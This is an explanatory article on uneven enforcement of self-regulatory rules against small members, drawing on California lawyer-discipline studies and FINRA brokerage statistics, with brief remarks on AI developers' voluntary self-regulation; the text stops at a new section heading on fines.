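# Uneven enforcement of self-regulatory rules against small members, from the professions to AI developers

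## What is self-regulation, and when is its enforcement uneven?

Self-regulation is when an industry or profession writes rules of conduct for its own members and punishes those who break them. Bar associations do this for lawyers, many trade associations do it for their industries, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems currently operate under a loose version of it. For at least 25 years, small members of such bodies have complained that they face prosecution for the kind of conduct over which large members reach quiet settlements.

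People in quite different trades make much the same complaint about uneven enforcement. InvestmentNews's *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that executives of small American brokerages have said privately for years that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for brokerage firms, goes after them because they lack the money and clout to fight back. They compare it to a police force that has to keep up its number of tickets. FINRA disputes some of the figures that a law firm has published on the subject. Above the Law's *Inequalities in Lawyer Discipline Demand Action* (2021) describes a similar complaint among California lawyers, that the disciplinary system pursues people who practise alone or in small firms while lawyers at the biggest firms break the rules and go unpunished.

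Part of this dispute is about the rules themselves. In the years after the 2008 financial crisis, seven small-firm candidates for FINRA's board took part in a webinar, which InvestmentNews covered in *Finra board candidates from small B-Ds air big gripe about regulator*. One of them, Joel Blumenschein, blamed a rulebook that lawyers write and that is the same for everybody. Mark Cresap, in a comment to FINRA, said that many small firms can live with the rules but object to the time that examiners spend on well-meaning firms with no customer complaints. Only Cresap's complaint is about enforcement. A rule that costs an eight-person firm more per head than it costs a bank may be a bad rule, but a body that holds both firms to it in the same way is enforcing it evenly.

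### What a self-regulator can do to a member

*Self Regulation and the Professions* uses a definition of self-regulation in which an industry or professional body sets and enforces the standards. Government rules may also exist, as long as the body carries the primary responsibility. Such a body is usually called a self-regulatory organisation, or SRO. The definition covers many kinds of body, and the difference that matters to a member in trouble is how much the body can take away.

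A licensing body can bar people from their profession. Nobody may practise law in California without a licence, and the state's lawyer-discipline prosecutors obtained 69 disbarments in the year to June 2025, according to the State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The profession shares this power with the California Supreme Court, which makes the final decision on suspension and disbarment. The rules also have the force of law. Australia's Professional Standards Councils (2021) contrast statutory rules of this sort, which override any conflicting rules of a professional association, with the merely contractual duties that members owe to a private association.

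A supervised SRO with compulsory membership can put a member out of business. FINRA is the standard example. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, an essay in favour of the same model for AI, that every US brokerage firm and registered representative (a licensed salesperson) must join FINRA to trade securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from its decisions. FINRA can fine a member, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. A bar on an individual ends a career in brokerage about as surely as disbarment ends one in law, so the line between a licensing body and a supervised SRO is not sharp.

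The harshest penalties under a voluntary code are expulsion and bad publicity. An expelled company loses its membership and may lose some customers, but it can stay in business. AI developers are in this position. Thomas describes their safety frameworks as purely voluntary, with nothing to stop a competitor from undercutting a company that spends more on safety. Most of the major developers belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it has no statutory authority, no compulsory membership and no government overseer. A member of such a body can also respond to an accusation by leaving, and the threat to leave carries more weight when the member is large. A brokerage firm cannot leave its self-regulatory body without giving up its trade.

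### From violation to appeal

Alder Securities is an invented brokerage with eight brokers. Its owner, Ruth Alder, is also its compliance officer, and it belongs to an SRO that works roughly like FINRA. One of the brokers sells a retired customer an unsuitable product that pays a high commission, and Ruth Alder approves the sale without reading the file. This violates the SRO's rules, but many violations presumably go no further because nobody notices them.

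The customer's daughter writes to the SRO, which is how it learns of the problem, though an inspector who happened to pull the file could also have found the problem. In complaint-driven enforcement, which starts from outside complaints rather than the body's own inspections, the people who complain determine whose conduct the body examines. At intake, a staff member decides whether the letter describes a breach of any rule. The State Bar of California opens an inquiry for every written complaint about a lawyer's conduct, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and may then close the matter or divert the lawyer out of the system before an investigator gets involved.

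The daughter's letter passes intake and an investigation begins. The investigator asks for emails, account statements and the firm's written procedures. Alder spends several weekends gathering them herself, where a large firm would pass the request to its compliance department. FINRA engaged Eckert and Paredes, a law professor and a former SEC commissioner, to review its enforcement. In *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (2026), they observe that staff have often made consequential decisions and reached preliminary conclusions by the time a case is referred to the enforcement department. Their review rests on dozens of meetings and personal judgment, with no analysis of case data, so it is a good guide to procedure but weak evidence about outcomes.

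The next step is the charge. Before bringing one, FINRA staff send a Wells notice, a letter that sets out the action they mean to recommend and gives the firm 30 days to argue against it. They can still drop the matter or issue a cautionary letter instead. If they go ahead, an office independent of the enforcement staff must approve the charge or settlement, as FINRA explains in *Working on the Front Lines of Investor Protection*.

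Eckert and Paredes write that member firms settle the overwhelming majority of disciplinary matters after negotiating with staff, and they concede that practical constraints can keep a firm from fighting on through a hearing and several layers of appeal. InvestmentNews' *Finra engages in rulemaking by enforcement* reports that the Financial Services Institute, a trade group, passed on accounts from members who felt that the threat of large fines was a way of making them settle. These are the members' impressions, and the article doesn't compare small firms with large ones.

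Alder is stubborn and asks for a hearing. A panel of one hearing officer and two people from the industry finds against her. It fines the firm $40,000, orders repayment to the customer and suspends Alder for three months. She appeals. According to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, a FINRA member in her place would appeal first to the National Adjudicatory Council, an internal body, then to the SEC and then to federal court. The sanction would not take effect until the council had ruled. Alder loses her first appeal and stops there because of her legal bills.

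Somebody could have dropped the case against her at any of these points. Enforcement selection is the name for this series of choices, which determine which suspected violations lead to proceedings. In California, for example, prosecutors opened 21,205 cases in the year to June 2025 and obtained discipline against 154 lawyers, about one for every 138 cases opened. This ratio shows only the order of magnitude, because the two figures do not cover the same cases (those that reached the State Bar Court that year had taken 757 days on average). Another 745 cases ended that year in a diversion agreement or a warning letter, neither of which counts as discipline.

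Almost none of this is public. California keeps investigations confidential until prosecutors file charges. FINRA cautions in its *Key Statistics* that its count of formal actions excludes the many investigations that ended informally or with no action. So if large members settle quietly, the published figures are unlikely to show it.

### Disparity and bias

A disparity is a difference between groups of members in how often they face proceedings or how severe their sanctions are, whatever the cause. Bias is the part of a disparity that remains between members whose conduct was the same. A body that relies on complaints could produce bias in this sense without anyone intending to.

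Complaints by small members tend to move from claiming that a rule affects small firms unequally to claiming that the regulator intends to harm them. Julie Kamps (2019), writing to FINRA from a brokerage firm to oppose a proposed rule, first predicts a disparate impact on small firms, then asserts in the next paragraph that FINRA's true priority is to force such firms out. Her evidence is that the number of broker-dealers fell from 5,892 in March 2007 to 3,989 in March 2017. A campaign against small firms could explain that fall, but several other causes could explain it equally well. FINRA (2026) suggests that competition, economies of scale in technology, regulatory costs and owners with no successor are likely causes of the decline, which continues today. The inclusion of regulatory costs gives some support to Kamps's claim about disparate impact, but not to her claim about intent.

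A disparity in enforcement can exist without bias, because the number of cases against a group equals the number of violations its members commit multiplied by the chance that a violation leads to a case. Suppose that small firms commit 40 violations, an equal number of large firms commit 20, and the self-regulator brings a case for half of each group's violations. Small firms then face 20 cases and large firms 10, a two-to-one disparity with no bias. If the self-regulator instead pursues half of the small firms' violations and a quarter of the large firms', small firms face 20 cases and large firms 5. The disparity is then four to one, with a factor of two due to conduct and another factor of two due to bias.

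Enforcement can also be biased when both groups face the same number of cases. If small firms commit 20 violations and large firms 40, and the chance that a violation leads to a case is still a half for small firms and a quarter for large ones, each group faces 10 cases. But a small firm's violation is still twice as likely to lead to one.

Undetected violations can't be counted, so people who need to judge whether enforcement is uneven use a substitute measure. California's legislature chose complaints. Section 6095.1 of the California Business and Professions Code forbids the State Bar to bring disproportionate numbers of proceedings against lawyers in solo or small practice unless the number of complaints against them is commensurate. This test is workable, but a biased system would pass it if clients of small practices complained more readily than other clients about the same lapse.

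Statistical studies have a similar problem. The State Bar of California's *Racial Disparities in Attorney Discipline Fact Sheet* reports that sole practitioners are more likely to face discipline than lawyers in larger firms, before adjusting for other factors. The Bar's research considered factors including a lawyer's earlier discipline, the number of complaints and how often the lawyer had counsel during investigations. Earlier discipline is partly evidence of conduct, although past selection also affects it. But a lawyer who does worse because she could not pay for a defence has suffered the disadvantage that small members complain about, and a model that controls for representation removes that disadvantage from the estimate.

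### Small is not the same as peripheral

A small member is a person or firm with few staff and little revenue compared with others under the same rules. The cut-off varies. The California statute sets it at 10 lawyers for a law firm, while FINRA counts a brokerage as small if it has no more than 150 representatives. A firm of 100 professionals would be large under the California definition but small under FINRA's, so findings about "small firms" in one group should be applied to the other with care.

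A peripheral member is one with few ties to the people who run the body, whatever the member's size. Small firms often lack these ties, but a member can be small without being peripheral. Joanna Mendoza, for example, practises law alone in Sacramento and is a former trustee of the State Bar. In Daily Journal's *Changes to bar discipline aims to aid sole practitioners*, she says that discipline has for years been harsher on sole practitioners who lack the resources of a large firm. She is as exposed as any other lawyer working alone if money and staff are what protect a member, but safer than an unconnected lawyer with fifty colleagues if connections are.

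FINRA deliberately creates members of this type by reserving board seats for small firms. FINRA (2026) scheduled an election for one of these seats, along with a large-firm seat, for July 13, 2026. A seat may not bring influence, however. Lisa Roth, a candidate at the earlier webinar, expected small-firm governors to face a board that was often hostile to their point of view. As of April 2026, Thomas notes, Elon Musk's xAI was the one major AI developer outside the Frontier Model Forum. Had it joined, it would have been the opposite type, a large member with few ties to the others.

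### What to divide by

In 2001 the State Bar of California told the legislature that sole practitioners and small firms made up nearly 95% of the lawyers under investigation and more than 97% of those it prosecuted, according to Daily Journal's *State Bar Issues Discipline Report* (2001). We can't tell whether 95% is high without knowing what share of California's lawyers worked in such practices. But if both figures describe the same pool of cases, small-practice lawyers under investigation were about 1.7 times as likely to be prosecuted as other lawyers under investigation. That could reflect worse conduct, weaker defences or bias among the prosecutors.

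Comparing enforcement across the whole membership requires choosing a denominator, and the choice can reverse the answer. Here is a hypothetical SRO with 100 member firms and 28 cases in one year.

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 90 | 10 |
| Professionals | 900 | 5,000 |
| Retail customer accounts | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Cases in the year | 18 | 10 |
| Cases per 10 firms | 2 | 10 |
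| Cases per 1,000 professionals | 20 | 2 |
| Cases per 10,000 retail accounts | 2 | 2 |

The large members in this example look five times worse per firm, and the small ones look ten times worse per professional, so either side could cite an accurate figure in its favor. There is no difference per retail account, because most professionals at the large firms serve institutions rather than retail customers.

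Real memberships are at least as lopsided. In 2025, 2,832 of FINRA's 3,184 member firms (89%) were small, and only 155 were large, meaning they had 500 or more representatives. But large firms had 83.7% of all representatives and small firms had 9.2%, as Investment Executive reported in *U.S. brokers post strong growth*. If small firms drew half of all cases in a year, that would be well below their share of firms but more than five times their share of representatives.

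The right count depends on the rule. For a duty that falls once on each firm, such as filing an annual report, the right base is the number of firms. For theft from clients, which individuals commit, the number of professionals is a better base, and for errors in handling orders, it is the number of orders. Even then, the number of cases may differ from the number of violations, because a single settlement with a large firm may cover thousands of faulty trades and still count as one case, just as Alder's single bad sale does.

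Comparing fines also requires adjusting for firm size. Roth told the webinar that it angered her to see large firms receive proportionately small fines while small firms received fines that were exorbitant for their ability to pay. Alder's $40,000 fine might equal her profit for the year, while a large firm could pay twenty times as much with little effect on its finances. Alder's fine would then be harsher relative to revenue, despite being much smaller in dollars.

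## Are lawyers and doctors in small practices disciplined more often?

The longest record of lawyer discipline by size of practice comes from California. The statute that forbids the State Bar to bring disproportionate proceedings against small practices also required it to check whether it was doing so. According to the text on Public.Law, the Bar had to count the complaints made against solo practitioners, small firms and large firms between April 2000 and March 2001, calculate the percentage it investigated and prosecuted, record the outcomes, and report to the legislature by the end of June 2001.

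Lawyers in small practices made up nearly 95% of California lawyers under investigation and more than 97% of those prosecuted. *Solo and small firms*, a 2011 column by Hebert, then the Bar's president, gives a rough base for judging these shares. It cites a 2001 survey in which more than half of California's lawyers said they practised alone or in small firms. If the true share was as high as three-quarters, a small-practice lawyer was about six times as likely as any other lawyer to be investigated and about eleven times as likely to be prosecuted. A lower share would make both multiples larger.

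These multiples are rough. Lawyers in the survey chose their own label, and Hebert calls his own firm of 17 lawyers small, although the statute's limit is 10. A later count in the State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* found only about one in three attorneys in solo practice or in firms of two to ten. But the statute calls for data only on solo practitioners and law firms. If the Bar left government and in-house lawyers out of its percentages, the right base is private practice alone, where small practices have a larger share. Because of this possibility, three-quarters is a safer guess than one half.

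The Bar also made its count in an unusual period. In 1997, Governor Pete Wilson had vetoed the bill authorising its fees, and the Bar laid off almost 500 employees, including most of its enforcement staff, as the California Regulatory Law Reporter recounted in *State Bar of California* (2001). Prosecutors filed 456 disciplinary cases in the State Bar Court in 1999, down from 901 in 1996. Investigators had a backlog of thousands of complaints and started with those that posed the greatest threat to the public. These presumably included thefts of clients' settlement money but not missed conflicts of interest between corporate clients. This triage could raise small practices' share of prosecutions without any favouritism.

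According to Hebert, an actuarial consultant hired by the Bar found no evidence that the Bar unfairly targeted small practices. He also reports critics' reply that large firms can head off a complaint by writing off part of a bill or settling confidentially with the client. The count required by the statute could not test this objection, because it leaves out disputes resolved before a complaint is made. Hebert was hardly neutral, since he had chaired the committee that oversaw discipline, but he thought the study was old enough that it should be repeated. The statute required the Bar to keep compiling the figures after 2001, yet ten years later its president was still citing the first set.

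### The gap in other states

Fortney and Zirke write in *Addressing Perceived Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Attorney Discipline* (2025) that other American jurisdictions also discipline lawyers in solo and small practices at far higher rates than their colleagues. Two counts allow a per-lawyer comparison. Rozema, a law professor, matched public discipline records to the employers listed in the Martindale-Hubbell lawyer directory, according to ABA Journal's *Using data, law prof finds many disciplined lawyers represent consumers*. Gifford, who works in the office that prosecutes lawyers in Wyoming, reviewed the state's disciplinary orders back to 2011 and writes in *Ethical Challenges for Small/Sole Practitioners* (2020) that the result alarmed him.

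| Group | Share of lawyers | Share of discipline | Discipline per lawyer, as a multiple of everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo practitioners (Rozema, in ABA Journal) | 30% | 56% of public discipline | 3 |
| Wyoming lawyers who practise alone or with one colleague (Gifford) | about 67% | 80% of all orders | 2 |
| California lawyers alone or in firms of up to 10, 2000–2001 (Daily Journal, Hebert) | more than 50% | more than 97% of lawyers prosecuted | 11, if the share of lawyers was 75% |

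The estimates differ partly because they use different comparison groups. Rozema compares solo practitioners with all other lawyers, including those in firms of two or three, who probably run similar risks, so the gap looks smaller. California's count groups those lawyers with solo practitioners. In Wyoming, government lawyers received 11% of the discipline, which leaves at most 9% for everyone in a firm of three or more.

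Because Gifford counted private reprimands as well as public sanctions, his figures somewhat weaken the suspicion that small practices only look worse because large firms are punished in private. They don't weaken the criticism Hebert reports, because a client who has settled with a large firm never files the complaint that could lead to an order.

Rozema also found that half of the disciplined lawyers who were not disbarred reoffended, which suggests that many sanctions reflect a real problem with the lawyer. But after being disciplined, many lawyers moved into fields with unsophisticated clients, such as criminal and family law, and a sanction may likewise push a lawyer out of a firm and into solo practice. If that lawyer reoffends, the second sanction is recorded as a solo practitioner's, even though the misconduct began in a firm. Discipline itself could therefore cause some of the threefold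 gap.

### Complaints, counsel and what remains

Leslie Levin, a law professor whom Fortney and Zirke quote, set out possible explanations in 2004. People with personal legal troubles may complain more readily than companies do, because they have fewer ways to get redress and are more emotionally invested in the outcome. An underfunded discipline system may win more easily against a solo practitioner, who has little money for a defence, than against a lawyer in a large firm, who may be able to point to the conduct of others. The system may also be biased.

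These explanations make different predictions. If clients cause the gap, lawyers in small practices should draw more complaints, and the gap should disappear among lawyers with the same number of complaints. If money for a defence causes it, it should disappear among lawyers who all had counsel. A gap that remains in both comparisons could be due to bias or to worse misconduct by lawyers in small practices.

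A 2019 California study of racial disparities in attorney discipline came close to running this test. George Farkas, a professor of education at the University of California, Irvine, tracked probations and disbarments up to 2018 among all 116,363 attorneys who joined the Bar between 1990 and 2009 and whose race and gender were on record. They made up 95% of everyone admitted in those years. The State Bar of California's *State Bar Conducts First of Its Kind Study on Racial Disparities* reports that 3.2% of Black men had been on probation, compared with 0.9% of white men, and 3.9% had resigned or been disbarred, compared with 1.0%.

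Farkas then used multiple regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. MacLeod (2020) reports in a memo to the Bar's trustees, *Consideration of Recommendations to Implement Changes to Address Key Findings*, that the racial gap was no longer statistically significant once Farkas controlled for complaints, investigations and legal representation.

When the Bar extended the analysis to solo practitioners, adjusting for complaints, counsel and other factors substantially reduced the gap between them and lawyers in larger firms. Even after the adjustment, solo practitioners were more likely to be put on probation. That difference was statistically significant but may be small, since in a group of over 100,000 lawyers even a small difference can reach statistical significance.

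The remaining difference was in probation, not disbarment. The rarity of disbarment probably doesn't explain this, because white men in the study were disbarred about as often as they were put on probation. Discretion is a more likely explanation. A prosecutor who finds that a lawyer has stolen from clients has few options, but a lawyer who neglected a case might get probation, a reproval or a warning letter. The pattern is consistent with a system that is stricter with solo practitioners when it has a choice, but also with solo practitioners committing more of the moderately serious offences.

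Complaints account for much of the original gap. The Daily Journal's *Black attorneys in California disciplined at higher rates, study finds* (2019) reports that sole practitioners and small-firm lawyers receive more complaints than other lawyers. Some cases begin without a client complaint, because banks notify the Bar when a lawyer overdraws a client trust account, which holds clients' money. In 2020, the Bar's threshold for ignoring an overdraft as trivial was only $50. MacLeod writes that among lawyers with many complaints, Black men were more likely to have a large number of these bank reports.

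Christopher Robertson, a law professor whom the Bar engaged to suggest reforms, thought the kind of practice might be the reason, because some lawyers handle client funds far more often than others. The same reasoning applies to size. A solo personal-injury lawyer runs a trust account without a bookkeeper, while a government lawyer usually has no such account to overdraw. Overdrafts therefore lead to more cases against lawyers who practise alone, even though the same trigger applies to everyone.

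Robertson was more critical of the effect of counsel. Black attorneys in the Farkas data were about twice as likely as others to go without counsel, and he took this as a sign that the system was "resolving cases on factors other than the merits". His argument applies to any lawyer who can't pay for a defence. MacLeod cautions that a gap between two groups may mean that the Bar disciplines one too much or the other too little. The same applies to firm size. If large-firm lawyers escape sanctions they deserve, leniency toward solo practitioners would close the gap at the expense of solo practitioners' clients.

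### The largest firms stand apart

In February 2025 the Bar's trustees heard the results of a second study. Jora Stixrud and Jacqueline Nguyen had analyzed data on about 122,000 attorneys from 2018 to 2023, according to Charles River Associates' *Calif. bar touts reduction in racial disparity in atty discipline* (2025). They examined practice sector and firm size as well as race, although the State Bar of California's *State Bar Study Shows Recent Progress Reducing Discipline Disparities* calls the findings on sector and size "initial".

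Davis Vanguard's *Structural Inequalities Persist in California Attorney Discipline Process* reports that 41% of complaints against solo practitioners went forward from intake to an investigator, compared with 17% of complaints against lawyers in firms of more than 200. The article dates the 41% figure to 2024 alone, but the study's data end in 2023, so the figure probably describes an earlier period.

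The largest firms and government lawyers appear to be the outliers in Davis Vanguard's figures, although Davis Vanguard treats the contrast as a red flag about solo practitioners. The rate was 13% for government lawyers, 36% for law-firm lawyers on average, and about 38% for in-house lawyers at companies. A complaint against a solo practitioner was therefore only slightly more likely to go forward than one against most other private-sector lawyers. The largest firms also pull down the law-firm average. If firms of more than 200 drew a tenth of all complaints against law-firm lawyers, the rate for the remaining firms would be about 38%. If they drew a fifth, it would be about 41%, the same as for solo practitioners.

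Money alone does not explain this pattern well. In-house lawyers work for companies that can often afford good counsel, yet complaints against them went forward nearly as often as complaints against solo practitioners. Government lawyers have no wealthy firm behind them, yet they had the lowest rate. The content of the complaints probably matters a good deal. Many complaints about prosecutors presumably come from people who lost a case and do not describe a breach of any rule. Large firms may also attract more complaints from opponents, since their own clients have other ways to get their money back.

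A polished reply from a large firm's general counsel may also end some inquiries early. To separate these explanations, the Bar would have to compare complaints that make the same allegation against lawyers in practices of different sizes.

Even a modest difference at intake matters because it multiplies the difference in complaints. Suppose that 1,000 solo practitioners draw 100 complaints in a year and 1,000 lawyers at the largest firms draw 20. At the reported rates, about 41 of the complaints against solo practitioners would go to an investigator, compared with between three and four of those against the large-firm lawyers, a ratio of twelve to one. Complainants account for a factor of five in that ratio, and the Bar's staff for a factor of about 2.4. Reforming intake could remove only the second factor.

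Later in the process, lawyers with counsel were less likely to face discipline and received lighter penalties, across more than 2,000 cases in the study. Most respondents had no counsel. In 2023, only 23% of white respondents and 18% of Black respondents had it, even though the Bar had begun to send notices urging lawyers to get it. Selection could bias the apparent effect of counsel in either direction, because lawyers with strong cases may think counsel is worth paying for, but so may lawyers who fear disbarment.

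### Inexperience, isolation and race

Lawyers who practise alone are often also inexperienced and short of money, and either of these could lead to trouble by itself. Bruce Arnold and John Hagan tried to separate these factors in a 1992 statistical study of Ontario lawyers prosecuted for misconduct by their law society. The risk was greatest for inexperienced lawyers in solo practice, and a recession raised it. One explanation is that beginners with no senior colleague and no savings make more mistakes and are more tempted to borrow from clients' money. Another is that the law society most closely watches the lawyers it expects to fail. In either case, simply comparing solo practitioners with everyone else attributes some of the effect of inexperience to practice size.

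Race raises a similar difficulty. In New Mexico, a State Bar task force reported in 1988 that Hispanic attorneys were 14% of the state's lawyers but 29% of those sanctioned. According to Fortney and Zirke, the task force's members attributed the gap to the kinds of practice Hispanic attorneys worked in. Of the 256 in private practice, 49% worked alone and another 30% in firms of two to five, the kinds of practice with the greatest risk of discipline. The members inferred this explanation from where the lawyers worked. To confirm it, the task force would have had to compare Hispanic solo practitioners with other solo practitioners.

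Gus John reviewed the cases of the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, in 2014. He found that ethnic-minority solicitors were over-represented among those facing regulatory action, and he linked part of the gap to their concentration in sole practice and small firms. A regulator could still be responsible for that part of the gap, because if it is too hard on small firms, a minority that works mainly in them will suffer more than others, whatever the staff think about race.

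The best-known British research on doctors is about isolation more than size of practice. The General Medical Council, which licenses the country's doctors and is funded mainly by their fees, commissioned Doyin Atewologun and Roger Kline to find out why employers refer some groups of doctors to it more than others. Statistics showed that employers were referring ethnic-minority doctors at more than twice the rate of white doctors, but the explanations in their report, *Fair to refer?* (2019), come from interviews and focus groups.

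Interviewees said that some managers avoid difficult conversations with doctors from a different ethnic group, so problems that a frank conversation might have solved become formal referrals. They also said that doctors in temporary or isolated posts had fewer colleagues to warn them or speak up for them. These are plausible accounts of how a peripheral member ends up in proceedings, but interviews can't establish how many referrals arise this way. Such a doctor may also work for a very large hospital, so being peripheral is not the same as working in a small practice.

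The State Bar of California reports that Black and white attorneys were placed on probation and disbarred at nearly equal rates in the latest five years of data. Complaints against solo practitioners still went forward far more often than complaints against lawyers at the largest firms. These results measure different stages of the disciplinary process, so they don't prove that the racial gap has closed while the gap by practice size remains. Davis Vanguard notes that new complaints against Black and Latino men were still more likely to reach an investigator than those against white men.

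Individual cases show why the suspicion persists. Chima Anyanwu, a Black solo practitioner in California, left a $4,000 fee in his client trust account for five weeks too long. Fortney and Zirke report that he received a thirty-day suspension and two years' probation for this and two other small infractions. During the same period, they report, the Bar repeatedly closed cases against Tom Girardi, a prominent lawyer whom a jury later convicted of stealing from clients.

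Statistics are of little help to a lawyer in Anyanwu's position. Even a real gap between groups may not show which members of the group would have fared better elsewhere, and the 1999 statute bars lawyers from using the Bar's 2001 report as a defence or in mitigation. Gregory Harper, a Black attorney fighting disbarment, had more success at first with the Farkas study, when California's Supreme Court sent his case back so that he could obtain all the data behind it. But after a hearing, the State Bar Court found too little evidence that the Bar had discriminated against him, and he lost his licence in January 2024.

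### Where the findings conflict

In all the American counts, lawyers in small practices receive more discipline per head. The evidence conflicts on whether the regulator adds to the difference that complaints already create. California's consultant found no sign of targeting in 2001, but the Bar's 2019 analysis found a difference in probation that complaints and counsel did not explain. These findings may be compatible, because "targeting" suggests a deliberate policy and the 2019 difference could arise without one. The later intake figures raise the separate question of why so few complaints against the largest firms go forward.

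An Oregon State Bar task force on discipline considered the charge of bias and questioned whether an objective assessment was possible. It decided that it lacked the time and resources to attempt one, and doubted that one would change anyone's mind. It also set aside proposals to consider the size and type of a lawyer's practice when deciding what to do with a case.

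## Are small brokerage firms punished more harshly than large ones?

Bar associations discipline individual lawyers, so their figures cover people at practices of different sizes rather than the practices themselves. FINRA can charge a brokerage firm as well as the people in it, so its record is more direct evidence on the complaint that self-regulators treat small members more harshly than large ones.

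Federal law makes FINRA, a private, non-profit organisation, responsible for supervising its member firms. FINRA (2026) lists its main sources of income as regulatory fees from those firms, charges for particular services, and payments from other regulators that hire it. Its board has governors from both the industry and the public.

Enforcement cases start differently at FINRA than in California. Eckert and Paredes write that FINRA's enforcement department typically doesn't generate its own cases. In a preface to their review, Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, explains that most matters are referrals from the staff who examine firms, monitor trading and run investigations. Investors also sent FINRA 11,908 complaints in 2024. But FINRA's own choices about which firms to examine and which findings to refer probably matter more than they would at a body that relies on complaints. Clients'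 readiness to complain, which accounts for much of the gap among lawyers, is presumably a weaker explanation here.

Nearly all cases against firms end in a settlement. FINRA's rules require the National Adjudicatory Council, which has up to 15 members, most of them from outside the industry, to approve settlements. For many years the council has delegated this job to a staff office separate from the enforcement department. According to Eckert and Paredes, council members have no direct input into the settlements this office handles. A brokerage that settles is therefore not judged by its peers, which weakens one version of the small firms' suspicion, that insiders from large firms protect each other when judging cases. If large firms get better settlements, the cause is probably the staff, policy, or the firms' lawyers.

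Members can contest disciplinary cases for a long time. The council ruled against Wilson-Davis & Co., a brokerage in Salt Lake City, and fined it $490,000. It also fined Byron Barkley $25,000 and suspended him from supervisory roles for six months. The firm and Barkley then appealed to the SEC, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025).

### What FINRA's own figures can show

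At the end of 2025 FINRA's membership, divided at its cut-offs of 150 and 500 representatives, was as follows.

| | Small | Mid-size | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 2,832 | 197 | 155 |
| Registered representatives | 60,329 | 52,564 | 540,984 |
| Representatives per firm | 21 | 267 | 3,490 |

A representative who works for two firms appears twice in these counts. FINRA reports the large firms' share of representatives as 83.7%, but its own counts give 82.7%. Nearly half of all members, 1,495 firms, have ten representatives or fewer, so Alder Securities, with eight brokers, is close to typical.

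FINRA reports 730 new disciplinary actions for 2024, up from 610 in 2023 but down from 808 in 2020. In 2024 it expelled four firms and suspended four others, and it barred 182 individuals and suspended 354. It also ordered $75.6 million in fines and disgorgement (the surrender of improper profits) and $24 million in restitution to customers. FINRA does not break these totals down by firm size, so they can't be used to calculate separate rates for small and large firms.

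Expulsions are too rare to settle the question, even if they were broken down by firm size. FINRA expelled 19 firms from 2020 to 2024. Large firms make up about 5% of the membership, so if every firm ran the same risk, we would expect about one of the 19 to be large, and there would be a nearly 40% chance that none were. Finding no large firms among those expelled would therefore be weak evidence of favouritism.

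FINRA's figures for individuals also count a three-month suspension the same at a small firm and a large one, although it can disrupt the small firm more. If FINRA suspends Ruth Alder for three months, her firm loses its owner and its only compliance officer, whereas a large firm that loses a branch manager can put somebody else in the job the next morning.

### More cases against small firms in 2025

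The best available figures by firm size come from the law firm CSG Law, which counted FINRA's formal actions for 2025. CSG Law found 103 actions against small firms, 27% more than in 2024, according to InvestmentNews. Actions against large firms fell by more than 30%, and total actions fell by 127, or about 23%.

These percentages imply about 81 actions against small firms in 2024, out of a total of about 550. Small firms' share of all formal actions would then have risen from about 15% to about 24% in one year. The totals are probably sound, because another law firm, Eversheds Sutherland, counted nearly the same number of actions, with 552 in 2024 and 431 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA's own total for 2024 is higher, at 730, presumably because it includes minor rule violations and cases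 that FINRA handled for stock exchanges.

The 103 actions come to 3.6 for every 100 small firms and 1.7 for every 1,000 of their representatives. InvestmentNews doesn't give the number of actions against large firms, so the same rates can't be calculated for them. About six actions against FINRA's 155 largest members would match the small firms' rate per firm. FINRA presumably brought more than that, so large firms probably had the higher rate per firm.

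Large firms would have had to face about 924 actions to match small firms' rate per representative. That is more than twice the total that Eversheds Sutherland counted for everyone, so small firms must have faced more actions per representative. Even if FINRA had brought all the other 328 actions against large firms, the small firms' rate would have been 2.8 times theirs, and many of the 328 must have been against individuals or mid-size firms. Ascent RegTech's *FINRA Progress Report* (2026), a blog post from a compliance-technology company, reports that new disciplinary actions fell 14.4% in 2025. The result also holds if that fall is applied to FINRA's broader total, which would leave about 625 actions, still far short of 924.

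The rate per firm is the better measure for charges over failures in a brokerage's anti-money-laundering programme, and the rate per representative is better for charges over unsuitable sales.

The change between 2024 and 2025 doesn't raise this difficulty, since the number of small firms barely moved, from 2,891 to 2,832. It is unlikely that small firms began breaking the rules a quarter more often just as large firms began breaking them a third less often. Changes in what FINRA chose to pursue, or in the mix of older investigations that finished that year, are likelier explanations.

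Chance could also explain much of the rise in actions against small firms. If cases arise independently, the difference between two yearly counts of this size has a standard deviation of about 14, so a rise of 22 isn't remarkable. In a longer comparison, CSG Law found that actions against small firms had risen by more than 90% since 2020, which implies 54 or fewer in that year. A rise that large would be much harder to explain by chance, but FINRA rejects the figure. A spokesperson told InvestmentNews that FINRA's own analysis showed a "far more modest increase", but the article gives no number. FINRA could settle this part of the dispute by publishing its count.

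CSG Law's figures don't fit a long-standing policy of sparing large firms. It found about 32% fewer actions against them in 2025 than in 2020, but the number fell by more than 30% in 2025 alone. Nearly all of the net decline therefore came in 2025, when FINRA was cutting back on enforcement generally and the Trump administration was loosening financial regulation.

Lisa Colone, who leads CSG Law's securities enforcement practice and was once chief counsel of FINRA's enforcement department, says the figures strengthen the perception that small firms are treated more harshly, but adds that the increase could have legitimate reasons. Her firm has a commercial interest in the subject, since its article urges small firms to be ready to defend themselves vigorously.

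The figures also fit badly with the small firms' comparison of FINRA to a police force with a ticket quota, since a body with a quota would be unlikely to let its total fall by more than a fifth in a year. They don't rule out a weaker charge, that staff who want results to show for their work prefer cases they can win quickly. Cook promises in the preface that guidance will tell staff to seek the right outcome in each matter, regardless of case numbers or fine totals. Eckert and Paredes suggest that FINRA do more to recognise staff who resolve a matter well without a settlement or a charge. Neither source claims that staff have chased numbers, but the advice suggests that someone was worried about it.

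### Do large firms make up for it in fines?

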